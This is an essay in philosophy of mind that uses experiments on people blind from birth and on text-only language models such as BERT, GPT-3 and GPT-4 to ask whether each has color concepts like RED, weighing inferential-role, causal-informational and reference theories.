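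The blind and sighted groups seem to have reached similar answers in different ways. Asked about the fairy tale book, one sighted participant mentioned the colorful ones at home, while a blind participant said that such books are for children and that colors get a child's attention. Other sighted people had rated how much each object's function benefits from having many colors, and these ratings predicted the blind and sighted estimates about equally well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84. But the two sighted groups agreed closely on how much the estimates differed within each pair (0.86), while the blind and sighted groups agreed less (0.51). Hauptman and colleagues suggest that sighted people were relying partly on visual memory. They recruited the blind participants at a National Federation of the Blind convention, so this group may not be typical of blind people.

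The difficulty that half of the blind participants had with the banana question seems to concern bananas rather than the concept YELLOW, since most blind people agree that school buses are yellow. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* summarizes an earlier study in which Kim and her colleagues found something similar with animals. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. This difference is no reason to think that blind people lack the concept LARGER, since they applied it to the other animals as sighted people did.

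On a holistic theory, disagreement about bananas would still give "yellow" a different meaning for blind and sighted people. But the theory has the same consequence for sighted people who disagree about apples, so the problem isn't specific to blindness. A localist would leave bananas out of the meaning of "yellow", as she leaves grass out of the meaning of "green". She is most likely to include inferences that connect colors with one another, such as the one from "orange" to "between red and yellow".

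### The order of the colors

In the 1970s, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper found that six adults blind from birth knew little about these connections. When the adults judged the similarity of nine colors from their names, their answers separated warm colors from cool ones but showed almost no order within each group. Sighted people's answers for the same names formed a circle, from red through orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet back to red.

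Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, got a different result with a similar method. She tested 16 college students who had been totally blind by six months of age, 16 who had lost their sight later, at about 15 on average, and 16 who were sighted. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of the nine color names by similarity. Marmor told them to treat two colors as similar if they blend into each other. A computer program then placed the names on a flat map so that the distances between them matched the rankings as closely as possible.

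All three groups produced a color circle. The map for the students blind from infancy differed only in swapping two pairs of neighboring colors, gold with yellow and purple with violet. Five of these students said they had thought of the rainbow, the spectrum or a color wheel, and ten said they hadn't, but both subgroups produced a circle. Few of the students had studied color at school. They had learned about it from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from talking about how to dress to please sighted people.

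A group's map can fit some members much better than others. The maps accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings, 72 percent for those who had lost their sight later, and 44 percent for those blind from infancy. Among the students blind from infancy, the figure was 83 percent for one person and only 8 percent for another. The lowest figure for any sighted student was 66 percent. Marmor's stricter criterion required the map to account for more than half of the variation in a student's rankings. All of the sighted students met it, but only seven of the 16 blind from infancy did.

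Students with higher verbal intelligence scores gave rankings that fitted their group's map better, but this was also true of the sighted students, so it may partly reflect the difficulty of ranking 36 pairs consistently. Every group's average score was well above the general population's. Marmor's results therefore show that a person who has never seen color can learn the color circle, but not that most blind people do.

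Later studies also disagree. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, reported that the rankings of their totally blind participants all fell outside the range of people with normal color vision. But Saysani (2017), in *How the Blind "See" Colour*, found that people blind from birth produced an approximate color circle for both basic and more descriptive color words. They had also learned some of the associations that colors have for other people. Marmor suggested that Shepard and Cooper had tested too few blind people to capture the range of what blind people know, and the variation among her own students makes this plausible.

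Even a perfect circle would not determine what a blind speaker's color words refer to. If the nine names were evenly spaced, one could turn the circle to any of nine positions, and flip it over in each, without changing the distance between any two names, which gives 18 ways of assigning the names to the colors. In one of these assignments, "red" and "green" trade places, "orange" and "yellow" trade places, and "gold" still refers to gold. Real maps are less regular, which may exclude some assignments, but the problem is the same as with the four colors considered earlier. It also applies to sighted people's rankings of color names, but we can also ask sighted people to point to something red.

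Other associations with colors do not clearly help settle whether people blind from birth have color concepts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life agree with sighted people that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly. Saysani (2019), in *How the Blind Hear Colour*, asked people to match tones of different pitch to named colors. Blind people's choices resembled those of sighted people, except that they did not distinguish red from green. This shows that a person can know the usual facts about red and green without sharing every association that sighted people have with them. Someone who knows that blood is red and grass is green may have no reason to give the two colors different pitches, so the result is not evidence that blind people confuse them.

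### Red-green color blindness

People with red-green color blindness hear the same talk about colors as everyone else but can distinguish fewer of them. According to *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, the condition affects about 8 percent of men and 0.6 percent of women of European descent, and people who have it probably see the world in bluish and yellowish colors.

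Color-blind people's rankings produced the ordinary color circle when Shepard and Cooper gave them only the names of colors, but when they saw the colors themselves, the circle collapsed because red and green moved together. Saysani found the same collapse when people with severe color blindness judged plain colored cards. When the cards also had the color names printed on them, the difference between red and green reappeared. With spoken names alone, the answers of Saysani's color-blind participants did not differ significantly from those of people with normal vision.

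A color-blind man can know how red is related to the other colors and still be poor at telling red things from green ones. People would usually say that he has the concept RED but often applies it wrongly. Anyone who thinks that having RED requires being able to tell red from green by sight must reject that description for about one man in twelve. A defender of the requirement could relax it to allow an unreliable visual response to red, but would then have to say how unreliable the response can be.

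One participant in Shepard and Cooper's study was a rod monochromat, someone who can see but has no color vision. This is probably the closest research has come to Mary in her black-and-white room. The monochromat ranked the color names roughly as people with normal vision did, while the totally blind participants did not. This is only one person, but the result suggests that the blind participants' difficulty may not have come from lacking experiences of color. A sighted person without color vision can still see which things other people are describing with color words, and this probably makes the words easier to learn.

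### Color in sorting

In all of these experiments, the researchers asked about color. Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007), in *Effect of congenital blindness on the semantic representation of some everyday concepts*, tested whether blind people use their knowledge of color without being asked about it. They gave participants three items at a time and had them choose the odd one out. Given a tomato, a strawberry and a banana, for example, someone might exclude the banana because it isn't red, or the tomato because it belongs in a salad. From many such choices, the researchers worked out how similar participants considered each pair of items.

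Color influenced the sighted participants' choices about fruits and vegetables but not the blind participants' choices. Most blind participants could say what colors the fruits and vegetables were, and the result held when the researchers considered only those who knew the colors well. Neither group used color to choose among household items, where it is a poor guide to what an object is.

This difference in how the two groups think matters to a theory like Block's, on which narrow meaning depends on the transitions a thinker actually makes or would make. A sighted person who thinks that a strawberry is red moves more readily to thoughts about tomatoes than a blind person does. But both may be ready to infer that the strawberry and the tomato have the same color, and differ only in how often they have a reason to do so. A blind shopper gains little from sorting fruit by color, since she cannot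 use color to find it. Theories like Brandom's, which concern the inferences people ought to make, give even less reason to treat the difference as one of meaning, because no rule for using "red" requires anyone to sort strawberries with tomatoes.

### Color words in the brain

Theories of embodied cognition predict a more basic difference. According to *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, these theories hold that knowledge depends on simulating perception and action, and their supporters point out that color words activate visual areas of the brain. A strong version of this view resembles Locke's because it implies that someone who has never seen red cannot simulate it and so cannot understand "red".

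Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to measure brain activity in 12 people blind from birth and 14 sighted people as they heard different kinds of words. Alfonso Caramazza, the senior researcher, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that the blind participants' responses to "red" and "justice" occurred in the same brain areas. Caramazza compares a blind person's knowledge of what "red" means to anyone's knowledge of what "justice" means in *How do blind people who've never seen colour, think about colour?* (Young, 2019).

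The researchers focused on the left anterior temporal lobe, which is on the side of the brain, toward the front. They compared words for things that blind people cannot perceive with words for similar things that they can, such as "rainbow" with "rain", "island" with "beach" and "red" with "square". In the blind participants, but not the sighted ones, an upper part of the region responded more strongly to words like "rainbow" and "red" than to their counterparts. A part nearer the side of the head responded more strongly to words like "freedom" than to words like "red" and "rainbow". For blind people, "red" therefore resembles "justice" in having no sensory features, but their brains also respond differently to words that refer to something in the physical world and words that do not.

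Wang, Men and colleagues (2020), in *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain*, found that the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe supports knowledge of object colors in both blind and sighted people, and that some other areas support it only in sighted people. These other areas need not hold a second concept of red, REDP, though someone who thinks that sighted people have one might locate it there. People also store what they know about a friend's face and voice in different parts of the brain, and they do not need two concepts of the friend.

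Brain activity alone cannot show which theory of concepts is right. An inferential-role theory allows the same pattern of inferences to depend on different parts of the brain in different people. Fodor allows different mental symbols to have the same content if they have the same lawful link to red. The embodied view is more vulnerable to evidence from brain activity, but the best evidence against its strong version comes from behavior. Blind people's explanations of why stop signs are red resemble those of sighted people, which would not happen if blind people could not understand color words at all.

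Activity in a blind person's visual cortex would not show that she was picturing red. Bedny and Saxe (2012) explain in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* that in people blind from birth, this part of the brain helps them understand language. It responds to abstract words and even to nonsense sentences with ordinary grammar, which offer little to picture.

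### Verbs of seeing

On Simonelli's theory, a blind speaker who fully understands "red" must know something about seeing. She must be able to infer, for instance, that Ann sees that the ball is red. If blind people had no grasp of "see", they could not make this inference, and even a hyper-inferentialist would have to say that they don't fully understand "red".

Blind children begin to understand verbs of seeing early. Hauptman and colleagues cite research by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman on Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that color is a property of physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. Young blind children also understand that a person can look without seeing. Blind and sighted adults largely agree about which verbs of seeing are similar in meaning. Bedny and Saxe conclude more generally that blind children acquire typical concepts of mental states.

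In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Hauptman, Elli and colleagues (2024) extended this research to verbs for things that only sight reveals, such as "sparkle". They scanned 21 adults blind from birth and 22 sighted adults while both groups judged how similar words were in meaning, and concluded that the brain can develop specialized responses to visual concepts without vision.

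This evidence makes it likely that blind adults can draw Simonelli's inferences, although none of these studies directly tested the inference about Ann. The blueberry study came close, because it showed that blind adults consider whether people will see something by day or by night. The evidence also suggests that blind people have some concept of other people's color experiences.

### What the theories imply about blind speakers

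Suppose an adult blind from birth draws the usual inferences about red, asks other people what color her clothes are, and acts on their answers. The theories imply the following about her.

| Theory | Does she have the concept RED? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Inferential role without language-entry moves | Yes | She can make all the inferences between claims. |
| Inferential role, with a visual response that each speaker must have | No, or only in part | She cannot judge that something is red by looking at it. |
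| Inferential role, with visual responses that the community must have | Yes, with incomplete mastery | She uses a word whose role includes other people's responses. |
| Lawful link through the thinker's own perception of red | No | Red things affect her thoughts only through people or devices. |
| Lawful link that can run through other people | Yes | Her thoughts about red depend on red things through what people tell her. |
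| Experience requirement | No, though she may have another concept of red | She has never had an experience of red. |

The first of these answers depends most on the experiments. Kim and colleagues found no sign that blind adults explain colors as if they were sounds or textures. If they had, a hyper-inferentialist would have had to deny that blind adults have RED. But Marmor's results suggest that the answer varies among blind people. The student whose rankings barely resembled the color circle may not have known that orange lies between red and yellow, which is one of Simonelli's examples. A hyper-inferentialist could say, with Brandom, that this student grasped the concept less well than others did. But then a sighted person who ranked the names just as badly would have an equally poor grasp of "red", even if she could pick out red things perfectly. That is hard to accept, which is some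 reason to think that inferences between claims are not all that matters.

The experiments provide no evidence about whether blind people can make language-entry moves, because the blind participants responded only to words for objects or colors, not to colored objects themselves. Marmor noticed this limit in her own results. She concluded that people blind from birth learn how color names are related, but that their color words are deficient in another respect, because these people would not know which things to point to if they suddenly gained sight. A theorist who requires every speaker to respond visually to red can therefore accept all the findings about inference and similarity and still deny that blind people fully have the concept of red.

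She must also explain why the response has to be visual. A device might play a certain note whenever it is close to something red. With practice, a blind woman might come to think "that's red" on hearing the note, without first thinking about the note or the device. She would then be moving from a perceptual situation to a claim, as a sighted person does. Harman's version of the theory includes red objects in the role, so it could count this as a suitable response. Peacocke's possession condition requires a visual experience and therefore excludes it.

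For theories that accept links through other people, the most relevant evidence is how blind people learn about colors. Marmor's students had learned from conversations, many of which must have been about things the other speaker could see. Blind people's agreement that school buses are yellow shows that they can learn facts this way that they could not have worked out for themselves. Their disagreement about bananas shows that they don't learn all such facts this way, but this hardly breaks the lawful link between their thoughts and colors. Someone who thinks that bananas are green would presumably change her mind if a sighted friend corrected her, and that readiness is part of the link. None of the studies found that blind people ignored such corrections or accepted them only as facts about how sighted people talk, which would be a more serious problem for these theories.

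Theories that require thinkers to be linked to red through their own perception of it are consistent with all these results, but their defenders still have to explain why thoughts about colors need a more direct link than thoughts about protons.

The findings also count against Locke's claim that a person who has never seen red cannot learn what "red" signifies, at least if understanding a word includes being able to reason with it. They are compatible with the narrower claim that some further concept of red can come only from experience. Blind people know fewer facts about the colors of particular things, pay less attention to fine differences in how similar colors are, and do not group fruit by color. The lack of this further concept could explain these differences, but Sundström's account, on which people without the experience are simply worse at recalling and using facts about color,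 explains them equally well.

Experiments of this kind could not have identified a thought that blind people cannot have, because the researchers asked every question in words the blind participants understood. To get around this, one might ask what would happen if a blind person gained sight. The twelfth-century Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl imagined a man blind from birth who had learned about colors from descriptions. Ibn Tufayl thought that if the man began to see, the colors would match what people had told him, and only the visual world and his joy in it would be new. Marmor's view implies that the man could not say at first which color was red.

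Evidence from actual patients cannot easily settle who is right. Bedny and Saxe report that people who gain sight as adults after years of blindness have severe and lasting problems with vision, so a patient who failed to name a red object might be unable to see it well. Even if a patient with good color vision hesitated over a tomato, that would not show that she had lacked the concept RED, because she might have had it all along and not yet have learned what red things look like.

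## Do text-only language models have color concepts?

People blind from birth learn about colors from language, but they learn language by handling things, moving around and talking to people about what is nearby. A text-only language model learns from writing alone. If it knows as much about color as a blind adult, writing contains enough information to acquire that knowledge. This would not show that blind people acquire it in the same way, or that the model has the concept RED.

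Developers train many current language models on images as well as text. Among the models in the studies below, BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 learned only from text. GPT-4 learned from both, so its results cannot show what a model can learn from text alone, even when researchers gave it only words and numbers.

### How text reflects the order of the colors

Some writing simply states how colors are related, for example that orange lies between red and yellow. But a program can also learn about colors from the other words that color words occur with. Suppose that "red" occurs in 2 percent of the sentences in a large collection of writing and "sunset" in 1 percent. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, they would occur together in about 0.02 percent of sentences. If they actually occur together in 0.1 percent, that is five times as often as chance predicts.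 Linguists express this as the words' pointwise mutual information:

log₂(0.001 / (0.02 × 0.01)) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3

Repeating the calculation for all the other words gives "red" a long list of scores. "Orange" probably has a similar list, since people also write about orange sunsets and orange flames, whereas "blue" has a higher score for "sea". By comparing the lists, a program can find that "red" is more like "orange" than like "blue", even if "red" and "orange" never occur in the same sentence.

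During training, a language model predicts hidden or upcoming words instead of calculating these scores, and a procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The trained model represents each word in a sentence as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Words that support similar predictions tend to have similar vectors.

Web pages are another source of information about color, because their code specifies colors by number. In a code such as #FF0000, the three pairs of characters give the amounts of red, green and blue light, from 00 (none) to FF (the maximum), so this code means pure red. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that these codes are embedded in pages of ordinary writing. A model can therefore learn from them to connect words with precise shades, including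 unnamed ones, whereas few blind people learn about color this way.

### Tests on models that had seen only text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding*, compared color words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with how people see colors. They used the names that 51 English speakers had each given to 330 color chips to work out where the typical red, orange and so on lie in CIELAB, a color space in which distance corresponds to how different two colors look. They then gave the models sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", and recorded the vectors for 18 common color words.

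In the first test, the researchers ranked pairs of color words by how similar their vectors were, and then by how close the colors were in CIELAB. They measured the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. BERT's best result with these sentences was 0.24, which means that its vectors and CIELAB would rank two randomly chosen pairs in the same order roughly 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colors, so it is probably real, but it is weak. Simple co-occurrence scores reached 0.17, and fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, reached 0.23.

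In the second test, a formula predicted each chip's position in CIELAB from the vectors of the words people had used for it. BERT seemed to do much better here. At its best, the formula explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did when the researchers shuffled the chips' positions. However, the researchers had weighted the word vectors by how many people used each word for the chip. If 30 people called a chip green and 21 called it blue, those counts alone show roughly where it lies, so even arbitrary vectors, one for each word, might have done fairly well. The simpler methods scored between 70 and 72 points.

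Abdou and colleagues also looked for features of text that help a model learn about color. Color words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched human color perception less well than those that describe many different kinds of things. Words that occurred in more statements like "the banana is yellow" did not match any better, although such statements might seem the most direct way for text to teach color. In preliminary tests, two models trained on images as well as text gave much the same results as the text-only models.

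*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether GPT-2 and GPT-3 could use what they had learned about color words to name color codes. Each model was given about sixty examples of color codes with their names. These always included six basic colors, but most of the rest came from one region of color space, such as the reds. The model then had to name a code from another region, such as the code for navy blue. GPT-3's first answer was right 23 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the largest version of GPT-2. When GPT-3 was wrong, it usually gave the name of another color, often a fairly close one.

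GPT-3 might have memorized the codes, because tables of color names and codes are common on the web. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole color space, so that "red" was paired with a code for some other color but the distances between the named colors stayed the same. GPT-3 was right 21 percent of the time, nearly as often as before. When they assigned names to codes at random, it was right only 11 percent of the time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the success with rotated codes as evidence that GPT-3 was not using a look-up table.

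Patel and Pavlick report the same pattern of results, with lower scores, when they accepted only the exact color name instead of also counting "blue" as correct for "navy blue". The looser scoring allows a simpler explanation, because a program that gave each new code the name of the nearest basic color would get some answers right, with rotated codes as well as real ones, without knowing anything about color words. But giving the answer "navy blue" when that name is not among the examples requires some knowledge of how color names are related.

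The rotated codes also resemble the exchange of red and green discussed earlier, in which the color words refer to different colors but keep their relations to one another. A sighted person who knew exactly what "red" means could also go along with the rotated codes for the sake of the game, so GPT-3's responses do not show that its color words refer to no particular colors until someone supplies examples.

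### Similarity ratings with and without images

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reports how GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the similarity of pairs of stimuli, including colors, pitches and tastes. The prompts identified 14 colors by code, and each included three human ratings as examples. For color, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and those of the text-only models, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, at above 0.6. The models might have encountered the human color ratings during training, because only the pitch and consonant ratings were new and researchers had published the color ratings long before.

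GPT-4's training on images does not seem to explain its better performance. Its correlation with human ratings was higher than the text-only models' average by 0.15 for color, but also by 0.16 for pitch and taste, which a model could hardly learn about from pictures. Marjieh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did better because of richer training on text.

They also asked the models to choose names for 330 color codes in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for dark blue and light blue, and GPT-4 divided the blues between them roughly as Russian speakers do. In English, GPT-4's color groupings were closest to people's, followed by GPT-3.5's and then GPT-3's. All three matched the human participants less closely than another group of people did.

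In these similarity tests, the researchers assumed that the model's red corresponds to the human red and asked whether the two have similar relations to other colors. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) dropped this assumption in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They had 426 people with ordinary color vision, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rate how different 93 colors are from one another. A program then searched for the best match between each model's colors and the people's, using only these ratings and no color labels.

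The program looks for the matching that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

Here D_ij is how different colors i and j are in people's judgment, D′_kl is how different colors k and l are in the model's ratings, and Γ_ik is the weight the program gives to matching i with k. If the program matches i with k and j with l, D_ij and D′_kl should be about equal, and any mismatch adds to the sum.

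| Compared with people who have ordinary color vision | Trained on images? | Correlation of ratings | Colors matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0.62 | 11 |
| CIELAB color space | Not a trained model | 0.71 | 4 |
| RGB (the numbers in color codes) | Not a trained model | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green color blindness | Not a trained model | 0.57 | 7 |

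The program would match about one color correctly by chance. GPT-4's ratings capture much more of the detailed structure of human color similarity than a standard formula can recover from the color codes. GPT-3.5 did much worse, though the program tended to match its colors with neighboring ones. The difference might come from the images in GPT-4's training data, the larger amount of text or other changes in training, which the experiment cannot separate.

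The success with GPT-4 shows that color space is irregular enough for similarities alone to identify nearly every color in a large set. This partly answers the worry that one could rotate the color circle without anyone noticing. But the matching relied on the assumption that the numbers from people and from GPT-4 both measured difference in color. If the word "different" could also change its meaning, matching the numbers would not determine which colors the words refer to.

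A successful match is also not necessary for having the concept RED. The program could not align the similarity judgments of color-blind people with those of people who have ordinary color vision, yet most people would say that color-blind people have the concept, so GPT-4's better score does not make it more likely than a color-blind person to have RED.

Agreement with people is lower for associations between colors and other things. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4 rated how strongly it associated each of 71 color codes with each of 70 words, from "banana" to "justice". For each word, its ratings correlated with those of people who had seen the colors at 0.67 on average. When the researchers split the people into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at 0.93 on average. The journal version, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*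 (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026), cautions that too little is known about models like GPT-4 to attribute differences in their performance to training on images.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment*, nevertheless argue that images matter. They compared human ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models agreed well with people about how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is, but less well about how much people experience things through each sense or through moving parts of the body. The median correlation for these sensory and motor ratings was 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4. The correlation for how much people experience something by seeing it was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4's advantage was largest for the ratings most closely related to vision.

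This is better evidence for an effect of images than a general improvement would be, but it is not conclusive. GPT-3.5 did no better on how easy a word's meaning is to imagine, with a correlation of 0.26, whereas GPT-4 reached 0.91. The text GPT-3.5 learned from very probably showed that a flower is easier to imagine than freedom, so GPT-4 may have just been better at interpreting the question. Also, a question about how much one experiences red by seeing it is about the experience rather than the color, so a poor answer may reveal more about a model's concept EXPERIENCE OF RED than about RED.

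Later work also finds that models differ from people in these ratings, but is less clear about the effect of training on images. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, three later models that were also trained on images. Every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's ratings differed from one another. Larger models did better, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, a newer model designed from the start to handle images and sound.

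### What blind people could learn from text

These results make it plausible that blind people learn some facts about color from patterns in language that nobody intends as instruction. *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence* (van Paridon and Lupyan) points out that speakers can learn how their community uses a word by noticing which words occur with it. This is especially useful when they cannot observe what the word refers to. For example, sighted people associate red with heat and blue with cold, and *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people blind from birth have very similar associations. People blind from birth cannot have learned these from seeing things like glowing embers, as sighted people could have.

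If blind people depend on language in this way, what they know should vary with the language they have encountered. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2026) describes research in which blind people varied more than sighted people in how they categorized colors, apparently because their experience with color terms differed. This fits the large differences Marmor found among her blind students.

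Language is a poor guide to some colors, however. Responding to research on what blind people know about how animals look, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* that sighted people's language gives blind people little help in learning the typical colors of animals. A likely reason is that people seldom mention a color that everyone present can see or already knows. This might also be why only half of the blind participants in one study said that bananas are yellow. Text-only models learn from the same uneven evidence. Abdou and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentences from Wikipedia in which language models could partly predict the colors of things but tended to overgeneralize.

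Blind people can also work out colors for themselves. One blind participant told Hauptman and colleagues that a fairy tale book would be colorful because colors attract a child's attention. The participant could have reached this answer without ever hearing the words "fairy tale" and "colorful" together. Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence*, argue that any sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language, biological or artificial, will recover many of the causal ideas that people reason with. If so, a text-only model might give the same answer about the book for much the same reason. One could test this by asking a model about invented objects, as Kim and colleagues asked people about green gems and yellow devices on an imaginary island.

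### Inferences and traces of inferences

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is the best-known inferentialist defense of language models. They argue that a model's words can have meaning without a direct connection to what they refer to, because meaning comes mainly from the roles that internal states play in relation to one another. They add that we can tell whether a model has the right internal roles only by examining how its internal states are related, not from its training text or the task it learned to perform.

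Abdou and colleagues examined this for color, but their experiment does not show that the models use the relations the researchers found. On a theory like Block's, a state's role consists of the transitions it takes part in, so we also need to know what a model's color vectors lead to. The experiment with color codes is more useful here, because GPT-3 had to apply what it had learned about color words to a new task. But none of these studies directly tested inferences such as the one from "scarlet" to "red" or from "red all over" to "not green all over".

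If a text-only model makes all of these inferences correctly, a critic could say that it merely reproduces inferences that people made in its training text. This objection is convincing if the model only repeats sentences it has encountered, but less convincing if someone tells the model that an invented object is scarlet all over and it concludes that the object is not green. The model would have learned this pattern from other people's inferences, but children learn it that way too. Inferentialists do not require speakers to discover the rules for themselves or to be able to state them.

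A better test is whether the model stops making an inference when it should. If it has concluded that Ann sees that the ball is red, as in Simonelli's example, it should withdraw this when told that she is color-blind, but not when told that she is left-handed. If the ball turns out to have red and green stripes, the model should no longer infer from "there is red on the ball" that there is no green on it. A model that handled a wide range of new cases like these would be doing what Simonelli's rules for "red" require. A hyper-inferentialist would find it hard to deny that the model has RED without adding a requirement to the theory.

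Brandom also requires speakers to commit themselves to what they claim. Someone who says on Monday that a ball is red and on Tuesday that it is green has to withdraw one of the claims or explain how the ball changed. A language model might keep its claims consistent within a conversation, but unless its developers give it some form of memory, it starts the next one with no record of what it said. It is doubtful that such a model can be committed to anything for long. But this would count against its having any concepts, not just color concepts. Brandom's parrot, by contrast, responds reliably to red things but can draw no conclusions from its response.

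Inferential-role theories that include language-entry moves give different answers depending on who must be able to make those moves. If every speaker must be able to respond to red things, a text-only model does not have RED. If only some members of the community must, the model might have the concept with incomplete mastery, provided it belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

### Whether a model's words refer to colors

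Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system cannot learn meaning from linguistic form alone. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes good at predicting what each will say. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person describes a new danger and asks for help, it does not know what things in the world the words refer to.

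In a color version of Bender and Koller's thought experiment, the octopus could learn that the islanders call some berries red and others green, but it could not tell the two kinds apart if shown them. A blind adult could not tell them apart by looking either. If this failure shows that the octopus lacks the concept RED, it shows that the blind adult lacks it too. To deny the concept to the octopus but not to the blind adult, Bender and Koller need a reason other than the inability to recognize red things by sight.

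*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, gives a reason to think the connection with red may already exist. They draw on Hilary Putnam and other philosophers who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on its history in a speech community. In Putnam's example, a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches still refers to elms because other people can tell them apart. The words in a model's training text already refer to things. If the model uses "red" as part of that community's practice, its word "red" may refer to red.

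This view also explains why the model's words do not refer to some permuted set of objects. People used "red" for red things and "green" for green things when they wrote the text, so the two words have different histories even where their inferential roles match. Color codes have such histories too. Screens turn a code such as #FF0000 into red light, and the people who write web pages look at the result, even though a text-only model receives the code only as a string of characters.

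It is less clear whether a model takes part in the practice. If ants happened to leave a trail in the shape of the word "red", the trail would not refer to anything. A person who knows little about elms can refer to them because she intends to use the word as others do, but it is not obvious that a language model has intentions. Unlike the ants' trail, the model's use of "red" depends on people's use of the word, through its training. But this kind of dependence is not enough for having the concept, because a photocopier can reproduce the word "red" from a letter, and the copied word refers to red, without the photocopier having any concept of red.

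The example shows that we need to separate what a model's words refer to from whether the model has concepts. A printed sentence can be about red because of the people who wrote it. To have the concept RED, the model would need an internal state that is itself about red, and causal-informational theories set conditions that a state must meet to be about red.

Someone who chats with a model can provide a link of this kind. If she types that her shirt is red because she can see that it is, her message causes the model's internal state for "red". If the shirt had been green, she would have typed "green". Like the blind adult's helper, she need not be perfectly accurate for the link to be lawful. In this respect, the text-only model is more than a box of parts that someone could build into a smoke alarm, because it already has a state that red things can cause through other people.

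But the state may be about the word "red" and not the color. If everyone swapped the words "red" and "green" tomorrow, a blind adult would soon hear someone complain that the lawn needs water because it has lost its red color, and she would realize that something had changed. If she still wanted to know which things were red, she would start asking which were "green". A model whose training had ended would go on responding to "red" as before. Someone could explain the change to it, but without memory between conversations, the correction would last only for that one.

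Fodor requires other causes of RED to depend on red things at each moment, not just because of past learning. The blind adult's readiness to correct herself helps satisfy this condition. A model whose weights no longer change may resemble Pavlov's dogs, which would have kept salivating at the bell for a while after the food stopped. This objection is weaker if the model can detect contradictions within a conversation and revise its answers, but it would need enough other information about the world to detect them.

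On theories that appeal to learning or biological function, whether a model has color concepts depends on what its internal states are for. On Dretske's theory, a state is the concept RED if it acquired the function of carrying the information that something is red. A model like BERT learned only to predict words, so the most natural description of its vector for "red" is that it carries information about which other words are likely to appear.

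*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that some language models can meet a more demanding condition. Their internal states must carry information about things in the world, and must have been selected for doing so. Training on human preferences may satisfy the second part. People judge a model's answers, and the training adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. If they reject "grass is red" because grass is green, the training favors certain states partly because they correspond to the real colors of things. GPT-3.5 was trained this way, so it has a better claim than BERT to have states that are about colors.

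The people who judge a model's answers reward what they believe or like, which is not always what is true, so a skeptic can say that the model's states have the function of tracking what people will approve of. This is a version of the argument that a blind person's concept is of whatever sighted people judge to be red. Part of the reply in the blind adult's case was that she can check one source against another. A text-only model can check only text against text, although this includes the reports of a vast number of people.

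### What the blind speaker has that the model lacks

A blind woman who learns that tomatoes are red already knows tomatoes by touch, smell and taste, as she does grass, blood and snow. She can hold a tomato and think that this thing is red. If her word "red" referred to green, her belief that tomatoes are red would be false. We could not make it true by swapping "tomato" and "grass" as well, because her contact with tomatoes and grass helps determine what those words refer to. Her color words are thus connected to particular colors through things she can perceive, even before we consider her informants.

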